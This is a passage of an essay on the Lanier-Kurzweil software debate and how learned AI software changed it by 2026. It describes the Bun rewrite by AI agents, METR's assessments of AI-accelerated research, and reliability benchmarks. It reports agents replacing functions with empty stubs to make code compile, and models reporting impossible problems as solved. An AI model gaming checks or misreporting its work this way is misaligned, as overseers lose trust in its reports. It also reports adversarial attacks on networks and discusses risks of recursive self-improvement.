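Lanier's example of credit ratings also supports Joy's argument more than Lanier seems to have noticed. The borrowers in it were drifting into the kind of dependence on machines that Kaczynski had described, and they arranged their lives around a program that Lanier himself called "pathetically simplistic".

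## 2000 to 2001: How Kurzweil, Dyson and others answered the software argument

*Edge* published replies to Lanier's manifesto from thirteen people in its discussion group, the Reality Club, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin and Philip Anderson, the novelist Bruce Sterling and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Kurzweil also wrote a long answer in July 2001. Two of Lanier's claims matter most for Joy's forecast. He thought that people could not write the software for an intelligent machine and that such software would not evolve by itself.

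### Sloppy code and evolution

George Dyson, a historian of technology and Freeman Dyson's son, agreed with Lanier that most code was bad, but thought this made computers more likely to come to life. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes most of his reply. Dyson wrote that "it is lousy code that is bringing the digital universe to life", because perfect programs would limit computers to what programmers had planned. He expected a soup of old subroutines and crashing copies of Windows to push computers toward methods that tolerate errors, as living cells do. He thought this should reassure people who love technology and unsettle people who fear it.

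Dyson appealed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked with computers that ran on vacuum tubes. Long Now (2004) summarizes a later talk in which Dyson explained that the first programs were small and sound while the machines were maddeningly flaky, and that the situation later reversed. In a paper published in 1956, von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The basic method is to have several parts do the same job and take the majority answer. Suppose each part is wrong one time in 100 and three of them vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two parts do, and the probability of that is

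3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about one in 3,400.

Dyson claimed that lousy code on reliable hardware would give the same results as reliable code on lousy hardware. But the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. Vacuum tubes more or less do, but three copies of a faulty program all make the same mistake. The Ariane 5's two guidance computers failed in this way. Having different people write each version helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. On more than 1,000 of a million tests, at least two programs failed together, far more often than chance would explain. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

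Dyson's claim about evolution does not depend on voting, however. Lanier gave the best answer to it six years later, in an essay for Cato Unbound. A small change to a living thing's genes usually has little or no effect on its body, so natural selection can build on slight improvements. But a small change to a program too often makes it crash, and a crash provides no information that selection could use to improve the program.

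A small change can break an ordinary program, but programmers can design around this. Dyson mentioned "template-based addressing", which means finding something by its shape instead of its location. An ordinary program might contain an instruction to jump to line 512, so adding one line above that point can ruin it. A molecule in a cell finds its partner by fitting it, wherever the partner is. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world whose small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and found their next instruction by matching a pattern. He started with a single program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which survived by using their neighbors' copying code.

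Software can therefore evolve if someone builds it to tolerate errors. But Ray's programs remained tiny, and nothing like an engineer ever evolved from them. Dyson also didn't explain how Windows, which nobody had designed to tolerate errors, would start to evolve. He had described the growth of real software more convincingly in 1998, when he said in Dyson and Brockman's *CODE* that nobody could engineer something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, so it had to be built up from parts known to work. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks big programs are impossible, but people still have to fit the parts together, and Lanier was complaining about how much of their time this takes.

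### Dennett and Brooks on what Lanier meant

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had named as a source of cybernetic totalism, asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or thought they were dangerous because they might succeed. Lanier's essay gives some support to both readings. Dennett suggested that a third reading was the most coherent, in which the totalists are wrong but people who take them seriously will create something else that is evil.

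That is a fair reading of Lanier, and his example of credit ratings fits it. Dennett compared the essay with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, whose own experience also shows that people can rely too much on software that isn't intelligent. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

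Dennett warned Lanier that, like Weizenbaum, he would attract fans who disliked technology and knew almost nothing about it. According to Jacques Du Pasquier, who quoted the reply on a mailing list in 2002, Dennett also told Lanier to "do some real criticism" and called it a foolish fantasy to expect physical immortality soon through cell repair. Lanier had guessed correctly that Dennett would think little of the wilder forecasts.

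Kurzweil quoted with approval Rodney Brooks's remark that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean". John Searle, the philosopher in the hotel bar with Joy and Kurzweil, was famous for imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that a computer running a program is like this man, who appears to understand Chinese but does not. Kurzweil added that Lanier, like Searle, just assumed his conclusion that a computer could not be as subtle or as conscious as a brain.

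On the question of consciousness, Lanier had asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" around the things they treat as deserving respect and rights, and said that his decision to leave computers outside it rested on faith. Kurzweil replied that computers could already accurately imitate a substantial cluster of neurons, and asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. An answer would not help anyone write better software, because a program can crash whether or not it is conscious.

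### Dinosaurs and the end of work

In the autumn of 2000 Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed a series of exponential curves. Lanier responded in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which *Edge* published on November 20. He agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster, but said this did not mean that computer science was improving at the same rate.

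Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space travel by plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle, and the recent failed missions to Mars. This curve would show space exploration winding down. Lanier did not believe that it was, but he thought Kurzweil's method was essentially the same.

Lanier's main example of a real trend that stopped was the growth of the dinosaurs, which got larger as they competed with one another. He imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that its descendants could one day touch the moon from tiptoe and would soon afterwards be as big as the universe.

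His other example was a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine. As Lanier remembered it, *Time* predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would have to work for a living and everyone would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. The article was a little more cautious. One estimate it cited was that 10 percent of people would still work, and the income was per family.

Lanier called this a reasonable extrapolation from good data and listed reasons it might have failed, including public rejection of nuclear power, lock-in to cars and freeways, rising inequality, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. These are mostly the kind of social forces that Brown and Duguid accused futurists of ignoring. A simpler explanation is that productivity grew exponentially, as Lanier said, but much too slowly to produce the result *Time* described. The typical American family had an income of about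 $7,500 in 1966, and output per hour roughly doubled by 2000. Doubling that income gives $15,000, half the lower figure in the forecast.

Kurzweil fairly answered that one wrong forecast in a magazine did not discredit all discussion of trends. Accused of choosing his data points selectively, he said that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trend clearer. He also asked whether Lanier could name a calculating device from about 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001, which Lanier obviously could not. The charge was stronger against another of Kurzweil's graphs, which put the Cambrian explosion of animal life on the same curve as modern inventions, because deciding which events in the history of life count as milestones takes more judgment than looking up a computer's speed and price.

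Kurzweil answered the dinosaur comparison by arguing that being larger may or may not help an animal, while cheaper computing always helps. This explains why people keep trying to make computers faster, but not why they keep succeeding. Faster airliners would also be useful, but apart from Concorde, airliners in 2000 flew no faster than they had in the 1960s.

He also argued that people look harder for a replacement as a computing method nears its limits. Progress in each of his five methods follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off. If each method improves computing 1,000-fold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every 20 years, the combined result is a doubling every two years. If a replacement took 40 years instead, the doubling time would be four years. Steady growth therefore depends on replacements arriving on time. Four had done so in the twentieth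 century, which is a reason to expect another but not a guarantee.

Kurzweil also disputed Lanier's claim that lock-in had held back transportation. He thought communication had met much of the need for travel, and asked why lock-in had not stopped the internet from growing. But the number of airline passengers worldwide rose from about 1.7 billion in 2000 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. The internet kept growing even though its basic design was very hard to change. Its original addressing system allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. In the 1990s engineers published a replacement with far more addresses, but a quarter of a century later only about half of Google's users were using it to connect to Google.

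Kurzweil's curves measured the speed and cost of hardware. Lanier had already accepted that hardware would keep improving, so even if Kurzweil was right about every curve, he still had to show that software would improve too.

### Kurzweil's case that software was improving

Kurzweil began by attributing Lanier's view to what a colleague, Lucas Hendrich, called "engineer's pessimism," in which people struggling with today's difficulties fail to see where their field is going. He wrote that biochemists in 1985 scoffed at a plan to read the whole human genome in 15 years because they had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it. But if the amount read doubles every year, the job takes only 14 years.

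Lanier did have this sort of history. He told Cave that he had spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that was not brittle. But knowing where someone's pessimism came from does not show that it is mistaken. Kurzweil's example also differs from intelligence because biochemists knew exactly how much of the genome was left to read, while nobody knew what fraction of the software for a mind had been written. Engineers who were pessimistic about fusion power, which was Holland's comparison, had been right for 50 years.

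Kurzweil then gave examples of complex software that rarely failed, such as the programs that monitor patients in intensive care and those that land airplanes. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and pointed out that the same could not be said of human pilots. These examples refute the claim that all complex software is brittle, which is not quite what Lanier had claimed. Kurzweil quoted his statement that it was "essentially impossible" to make complex software that was reliable but modifiable, but left out the next sentence, which says that people can approximate this goal "only at great expense".

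The space shuttle's flight software shows how much reliable software can cost. Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* in 1996 that it had about 420,000 lines and that its last three versions had contained only one error each. About 260 people worked on it, and it cost $35 million a year, or more than $80 per line. The specification for letting the shuttle navigate by satellite, which changed about 1.5 percent of the program, ran to 2,500 pages. Software this good is possible, but few organizations would pay for it, and a self-improving robot would have to change far more than 1.5 percent of its code.

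In 2009, automatic landing also contributed to a crash. A faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines jet approaching Amsterdam indicated that the plane was already at the runway, so the automatic throttle cut the engines' power, as it was supposed to do just before touchdown. The pilots noticed too late, and nine people died. The software had done what its programmers intended, but in a situation they had not planned for, which is what Lanier meant by brittleness.

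Lanier had also complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had 15 years earlier. Kurzweil invited him to do a day's work on a 15-year-old computer, and denied that old software was better in any way. He explained that delays persisted because users always wanted new features more than speed. Kurzweil was right that few people would have gone back, but Lanier was right about the keypress. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu filmed various computers to measure how long they took to show a typed letter, and an Apple IIe from 1983 was faster than any of the modern ones.

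Kurzweil's most impressive example was speech recognition, a field in which he had founded a company.

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it to a new user | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

Lanier had already conceded in the manifesto that speech recognition had improved, so the example did not contradict him, but he might have asked why it had improved so much. The price for each word of vocabulary fell from $5 to a twentieth of a cent in 16 years. This 10,000-fold improvement amounts to one doubling every 1.2 years, close to the rate at which hardware was improving. Some of the fall came from selling many more copies. Faster chips also helped directly, because they let speech programs learn statistics from recordings and compare a great many possible sentences with what they heard,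 which did work that programmers could not do by writing rules.

### Thirty years of doubling

Programmers' productivity had improved much more slowly than computing power. Kurzweil, who had been writing software for 40 years, said that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled about every year.

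| Years | Programmers' productivity | Computing power for a given price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 64 times |
| 12 | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 18 | 8 times | About 262,000 times |
| 24 | 16 times | About 17 million times |
| 30 | 32 times | About 1.07 billion times |

After 30 years, hardware would have improved about 34 million times as much as programmers' productivity. Programmers would need 180 years to match the billionfold improvement that hardware achieved in 30. With Joy's slower doubling time of 18 months, hardware would improve about a millionfold in 30 years, which is still some 33,000 times the gain in productivity.

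Kurzweil presented these figures as a rebuttal because they show software productivity growing exponentially too. But they support most of what Lanier had said, that software had not kept up with hardware. They are also consistent with Fred Brooks's prediction that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, since at Kurzweil's rate their productivity would only about triple in that time.

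A 32-fold gain might still be enough if programmers in 2001 were already close to writing a mind, but nobody on either side thought they were. Kurzweil's dates also show that he was not counting on better programmers. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's power by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. Programmers could do little to close that gap in ten years if they became only three times as productive.

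Kurzweil's forecast therefore required computing power to take the place of code that people write by hand. If it could, the billionfold growth in hardware would largely make up for the slow progress of programmers. He thought this could happen if scientists copied the brain's methods or if programs organized themselves.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his plan for the software and had instead accused him of relying on a miracle. His plan was to copy the brain's several hundred regions in software. A program would only have to produce the same results as a whole cluster of neurons, which can take much less computing than imitating each one.

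Kurzweil's best evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When Watts used his model to process sound before it reached a speech recognition program, the program could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier programs could not do. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all brain regions within 30 years.

The example of the brain answers Lanier's argument that large problems can be too much for even fast computers. Connections between neurons work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet brains recognize faces and understand speech in a fraction of a second. Whatever methods they use cannot require an impossible amount of computing.

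Brain scanning is a weaker answer to the claim that nobody knew how to write the software. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons. Fifteen years later, nobody could use the map to build a program that behaved like the worm, because it showed which neurons were connected but not how strongly or to what effect. Faster brain scanners produce more data, but researchers may not understand the data any faster. Lanier had allowed that "unforeseen intellectual achievements" could solve the software problem, and Kurzweil was in effect predicting one.

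Kurzweil also argued that the software need not be enormous. He estimated that removing the repetition from the human genome's roughly 800 million bytes of data would leave about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much data as the genome contains, so the genes cannot specify every connection. They specify a process that begins with a good deal of randomness, and the connections then organize themselves as the child encounters the world.

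At about 50 characters a line, 23 million bytes is around 460,000 lines, slightly longer than the space shuttle's program. If Kurzweil was right, a few hundred people could type out something as long as the instructions for a brain, but they would still have to know what to type. Those instructions took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and they work only inside a cell that can read them and a body that can gather years of experience. The argument shows that a mind might not need a program too large for people to manage, which weakens Lanier's case considerably, but it doesn't establish when anyone would find the right program.

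### Programs that organize themselves

Kurzweil worked on pattern recognition, where researchers rarely wrote out all the rules. They used neural networks, statistical models and genetic algorithms, and let the program adjust itself to examples. Kurzweil argued that these methods could make a system more complex "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems".

To read handwriting, for example, a programmer might write a rule that a 7 has a horizontal bar and a diagonal stroke, but the rule fails on a 7 with a faint bar. A neural network adds up weak evidence from thousands of connections, so a faint bar reduces the total for a 7 but does not necessarily change the network's answer. The programmer writes only the short procedure that adjusts the connections as the computer works through examples. By the late 1990s, networks designed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell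 Labs were reading more than a tenth of the checks written in the United States.

This part of Kurzweil's reply addressed Lanier's argument most directly. If software is brittle because people write its rules by hand, as Holland also thought, then making it a different way might avoid the problem, and faster computers would help because they can work through more examples. Lanier was right in 2000 that evolving software had brought no general improvement, but Kurzweil expected computers to become a billion times more powerful than the ones researchers had been using.

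Kurzweil favored self-organizing methods, but he agreed with Lanier that a huge genetic algorithm would get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Similarly, a walker in thick fog who always heads downhill may end up in a ditch instead of the valley. Kurzweil expected models of the brain to show researchers where to start. Self-organizing methods later worked much better than his plan to copy the brain.

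Kurzweil wrote that these methods could produce subtle behavior that their designers could not predict. He mentioned this only as an attraction, but it is also a drawback. It would hardly reassure someone who worries about machines escaping human control, because a program that copes with situations its designers never imagined may also do things they never imagined.

Lanier soon moved closer to Kurzweil on the remedy. In Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, he contrasted ordinary software, whose parts have to follow exact protocols, with software whose parts would recognize patterns in one another. Without a change of this kind, he said, nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. Windows 2000 already had nearly 30 million by common estimates, though an operating system is arguably many programs. In *Why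 Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003), Lanier suspected that the founders of computer science had got a few important starting points wrong. If so, the trouble was not intrinsic to software, and the protection he had seen in bad software could disappear once somebody found better starting points.

### What Joy concluded from bad software

Joy knew as well as Lanier did that software was unreliable, but months before Lanier's manifesto he had taken this as a sign that the robot future would go badly. In his *Wired* essay, Joy called it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people had so much trouble making relatively simple things work, and said that the fragility of his own systems humbled him. *Wired* later published Lanier's opposite conclusion from the same fact. Its version of his essay had the subtitle "Why stupid software will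 save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", according to Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

Brittleness can support either conclusion because a dangerous machine has some software that lets it do its job and some that keeps it within limits. Lanier was thinking of failures that stop the machine, while Joy was thinking of a machine that works but does not do what its designers wanted.

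A simple model shows how the two fit together. Suppose a robot needs 500 pieces of software to do its job and another 50 as safeguards, and each piece works or fails independently. The robot is dangerous if it can do its job and at least one safeguard fails.

| Chance that each piece works | Robot can do its job | At least one safeguard fails | Robot is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 39% | 0.3% |
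| 99.9% | 61% | 5% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With very bad software, the robot almost never runs, and Lanier is right that people are fairly safe. Better software makes the danger about ten times greater, because the robot now usually runs and its safeguards still sometimes fail. The danger falls again only when the software becomes very good. The numbers are invented, and real failures are not independent, but the danger will peak with software of middling quality whenever a machine can become useful before its safeguards are dependable.

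Companies' habits make this more likely. They fix faults that stop a machine from working, because those annoy customers at once, but a faulty safeguard may go unnoticed until someone needs it. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Its manufacturer had removed the hardware that prevented overdoses in earlier models and relied on software instead. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before an operator there, in 1986, corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software missed the change and the beam fired at a dangerous strength. The software was bad but worked well enough for hospitals to keep using the machine, which gave massive overdoses to six people in all, several of whom died.

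## 2012 to 2026: What learned software did to the argument

Neural networks had been reading checks since the 1990s, but most programmers paid them little attention until 2012. That year one of them won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name what a photograph shows. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million labeled pictures. For 15.3 percent of the test photographs, none of its five best guesses was right, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its design owed a lot to Yann LeCun's check readers, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers, while LeCun's best-known network had 60,000. Training it took most of a week on two video-game graphics cards.

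In 2000, Lanier doubted that faster hardware would make neural networks do anything remarkable. The 2012 result was an early sign that he was wrong.

### Software that bends

The programmer of a neural network writes a short procedure for learning, and the network's behavior comes from numbers that the procedure fits to data. Take a network with a single number, w, which it multiplies by its input. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With w set to 1, the network answers 2, and the square of its error is 16. The procedure then works out how quickly the squared error changes as w changes:

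2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that raising w reduces the error. The procedure raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say a twentieth, which takes it to 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, the squared error drops to 5.76, and after more rounds w settles at 3. In a large network, the procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the same way at once.

The method works because a small change in w makes a small change in the answer. Lanier complained in 2006 that ordinary code lacks this property, so he correctly identified what software would need to improve by small steps. He and Kurzweil also expected a large search of this kind to get stuck. This was a smaller problem than they feared, because with millions of numbers to adjust, some direction nearly always still reduces the error.

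Learned software also tolerates damage. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about 89 percent of the connections in a copy of the 2012 network and retrained the rest with no loss of accuracy. An operating system with 89 percent of its lines deleted could not be expected to start. But networks don't always fail gradually. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could make a network misname a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Random noise rarely has this effect, but a deliberate search can usually find such a change.

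More computing power can also make a learned program more accurate, whereas it only makes a payroll program produce the same answers sooner. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how well language models predicted the next word of a text. The models' error, on the standard measure, was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times the computing therefore cut the error by 11 percent. A millionfold increase, which Joy had expected by 2030, would cut it by half.

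That result supports Lanier more than it may seem to. He had said that a machine a million times faster would not be anything like a million times better, and by this measure it is twice as good. But he wrongly assumed that such a gain would matter little. Models that predicted words with somewhat fewer errors could also translate, write programs and answer questions that earlier ones could not.

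| | Hand-written program | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behavior | Rules that a programmer writes | Numbers fitted to data |
| Effect of a small internal change | Often a crash | Usually a slightly different answer |
| Effect of much more computing | The same answers, sooner | Better answers, after retraining |
| Typical failure | It stops | It gives a plausible wrong answer |

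The part of learned software that people write can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which trains a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has about 600 lines. It runs on large libraries and an operating system that people wrote by hand, so learned software has not replaced brittle, conventional software. But it lets programs do much more without becoming much longer.

### Go after Holland

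Go was a good test because Holland had used it to show that faster hardware would not be enough. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, described their Go program, AlphaGo, in *Nature* in January 2016. It used two kinds of neural network. The first was trained on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57 percent of them correctly. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The second learned to estimate which player was ahead. During a game, AlphaGo explored only the moves that the first network rated as promising, and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

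In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Deep Blue had won at chess 19 years before. AlphaGo won differently: in its first match against a professional, in October 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. The timing alone could have suggested that faster hardware explained the win, because on the arithmetic in Holland's example, with the standard shortcut, hardware would have needed about 21 years to make up the difference between the two games.

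Holland had died two months before that match. He was right that a Go program would have to recognize patterns and learn. His claim that AI lacked a good enough theory held up less well, because DeepMind's engineers had no theory of what makes a good Go move and did not need one.

DeepMind soon dropped the human examples as well. AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. Lanier had seen no evidence for this sort of self-improvement. It depends, though, on the program finding out at the end of each game who won. Koza's antenna designs also had a clear measure of success, which most problems in life lack.

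Lee's only win came in the fourth game, in which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability to his 78th move and replied to it badly. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, the program's estimate of its own chances stayed at about 70 percent until the 87th move. By then it had been losing for some time, but it kept playing. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any person. He used a weakness that other researchers had trained a program to find. KataGo could fail to detect a danger to a large ring of its own stones that an ordinary club player would have noticed.

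### The part of Kurzweil's answer that worked

Kurzweil had suggested that computing power could replace hand-coded software if programs organized themselves or scientists copied the brain. AlphaGo and the language models are strong evidence for the first possibility.

The second has gone much more slowly. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union put hundreds of millions of euros into the Human Brain Project, which he initially led. The project closed in 2023 without such a model. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. By then the public had been talking with chatbots for almost two years. Building a chatbot did not require reverse-engineering a brain region, although neuroscience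 did supply some useful hints. The layout of LeCun's networks, for example, goes back to studies of how cats see.

Kurzweil's hardware curve did not hold up perfectly either. It predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2023. Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600 in late 2022 and managed about 1.3 × 10^15, even counting the very rough arithmetic that neural networks can use. That was less than a twentieth of what the curve predicted for the price. Companies made up the difference by spending more and training their models on thousands of chips. Moravec and Kurzweil had imagined intelligence arriving when an ordinary buyer could afford the hardware, but it arrived first in data centers that only very rich companies could afford. For a time, this also kept it out of the hands of the lone individuals Joy worried about.

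### Rewriting old programs

Lanier's complaint about lock-in was that old software had become too expensive to change. In 2026 engineers began to give the work of changing it to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a computer or the internet to carry out tasks over many steps.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one case in detail. Jarred Sumner had written Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, in the language Zig. Zig makes programmers decide when to free each piece of memory, and his team's mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought that translating them would take three engineers about a year, during which they could fix nothing else, so they would never have done it. He wrote that the choice of language had been "a one-way decision" for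 a project like Bun.

In May 2026 Sumner, who works for Anthropic, gave the job to its model Claude, with about 64 copies working at once. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. For each file, one copy then wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers could see the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. When the first draft was complete, none of it worked. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, followed by every failure in Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

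Early on, some copies undid one another's work. Others, told to get the code to compile, replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner usually dealt with such problems by changing the instructions and running the step again rather than correcting the code himself. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. When he had each version build the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old one was using 6,745 megabytes of memory by the end and the new one 609.

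Anthropic moved Claude Code, its programming tool, to the new Bun in June, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in his own copy of Claude Code, which persuaded him that the rewrite was running on millions of devices. Bun, a layer of software that other programs depend on, changed in 11 days, although Lanier had argued that such layers can change only slowly.

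If Sumner's figure of three engineers for a year is right, one person working for 11 days did about 100 times as much per day as each of those engineers would have. Kurzweil said in 2001 that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, and at that rate the same improvement would have taken 40 years. Mitchell Hashimoto, another well-known programmer, concluded in a comment Willison quoted that languages used to lock a project in and "they're increasingly not so".

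Kelley (2026), Zig's creator, was more critical. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he recalled that when Sumner first took up Zig, Sumner rushed at problems he was not yet equipped to solve and got mediocre results. If Kelley is right, Bun may have had more room for improvement than most programs. That hardly helps Lanier's argument, though, since hurried code was a large part of his complaint.

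A better reason for caution is that the job was a rebuild. The old version of Bun already defined what the program should do, which is where Fred Brooks's essential difficulties lie. Its tests were written in a language that did not need translating, so the agents could always check their work, and few programs have tests with a million checks. The rewrite shows that old design choices can be much easier to undo than Lanier thought, but it is weaker evidence that AI can design something large and new.

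Some lock-in remains even here. Bun still relies on a C++ JavaScript engine that the agents did not change, and it often runs on Linux, whose success dismayed Lanier in 2000.

### Software that helps to write its successor

Lanier had also doubted that people could write software able to design its own successors. People instead trained such software, which was not writing it in his sense. In 2026 it was still an open question how much the software helped to design its successors.

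The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers go faster.

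Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. For all developers' models together, the ratio was 1.4. METR said the true figure for Anthropic could be nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Writing code faster speeds up research by much less. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, then under a standard economic formula their total output would grow by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, because the other half of their work has not sped up.

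Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, stated in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

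These statements can both be true. Recursive self-improvement there meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next model. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more of that help just to maintain its pace. Other possible explanations are that Anthropic's models are better at research or that the two companies measure progress differently.

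Either way, AI now does a good part of the work of making better AI, which Lanier did not expect. Whether progress runs away depends on how much each generation of models shortens the development of the next. If one generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (12 + 6 + 3 and so on) never exceeds 24 months. Progress would then explode within two years unless something else, such as the supply of chips, limited it. If each generation cuts the time by only a tenth, the same sum comes to ten years. If people remain the bottleneck, the time may soon stop shrinking. A single measured doubling is consistent with all three cases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but one could still appear.

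A company may also misjudge whether its models have crossed its own risk thresholds. In August Anthropic published its assessment of the risks from automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

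### Failing without a crash

Learned software is still unreliable, and easy questions show this best. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. A typical one is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across a group.

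Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right

0.97^4 = 0.885

or 88.5 percent of the time. So the leading models seem to make scattered slips more than they suffer from a few permanent blind spots. In every group, each of the five could get at least one answer right. The same arithmetic is harsher on long tasks. At 97 percent a step, an agent would get through 100 steps without a mistake less than 5 percent of the time.

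Agents nevertheless finish much longer tasks than that, because they can notice and correct mistakes. Kelly and colleagues also made their exam deliberately hard by keeping only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Vision accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers and was where extra reasoning helped least.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeating a question word for word with rephrasing it. On one set of questions, a small model called Qwen-3 8B was inconsistent about 7 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17 percent when it changed. The models tested were small or old, but sensitivity to a change that should not matter is close to what Lanier meant by brittleness.

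The two failures differ in how easily they are noticed. When the Ariane 5's guidance software received a number it could not handle, it shut down, and everyone knew within seconds that something had failed. A language model that miscounts the mugs gives its answer in the same confident prose as a correct one. Kelly and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "reliability" to mean consistently correct answers and leaving aside whether the system stays up. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) even describes models that recognized that a problem had no solution and still reported it as solved.

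A crash is a nuisance, but it limits the damage and shows people where to look. A wrong answer that looks right may pass straight into whatever depends on it. But a system that rarely stops can be checked and corrected while it runs, which is how Sumner's reviewers caught so many errors. A program that reviews similar programs may miss the same errors they do, much as Knight and Leveson's independent programmers made mistakes on the same hard cases.

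### The break-in of 2026

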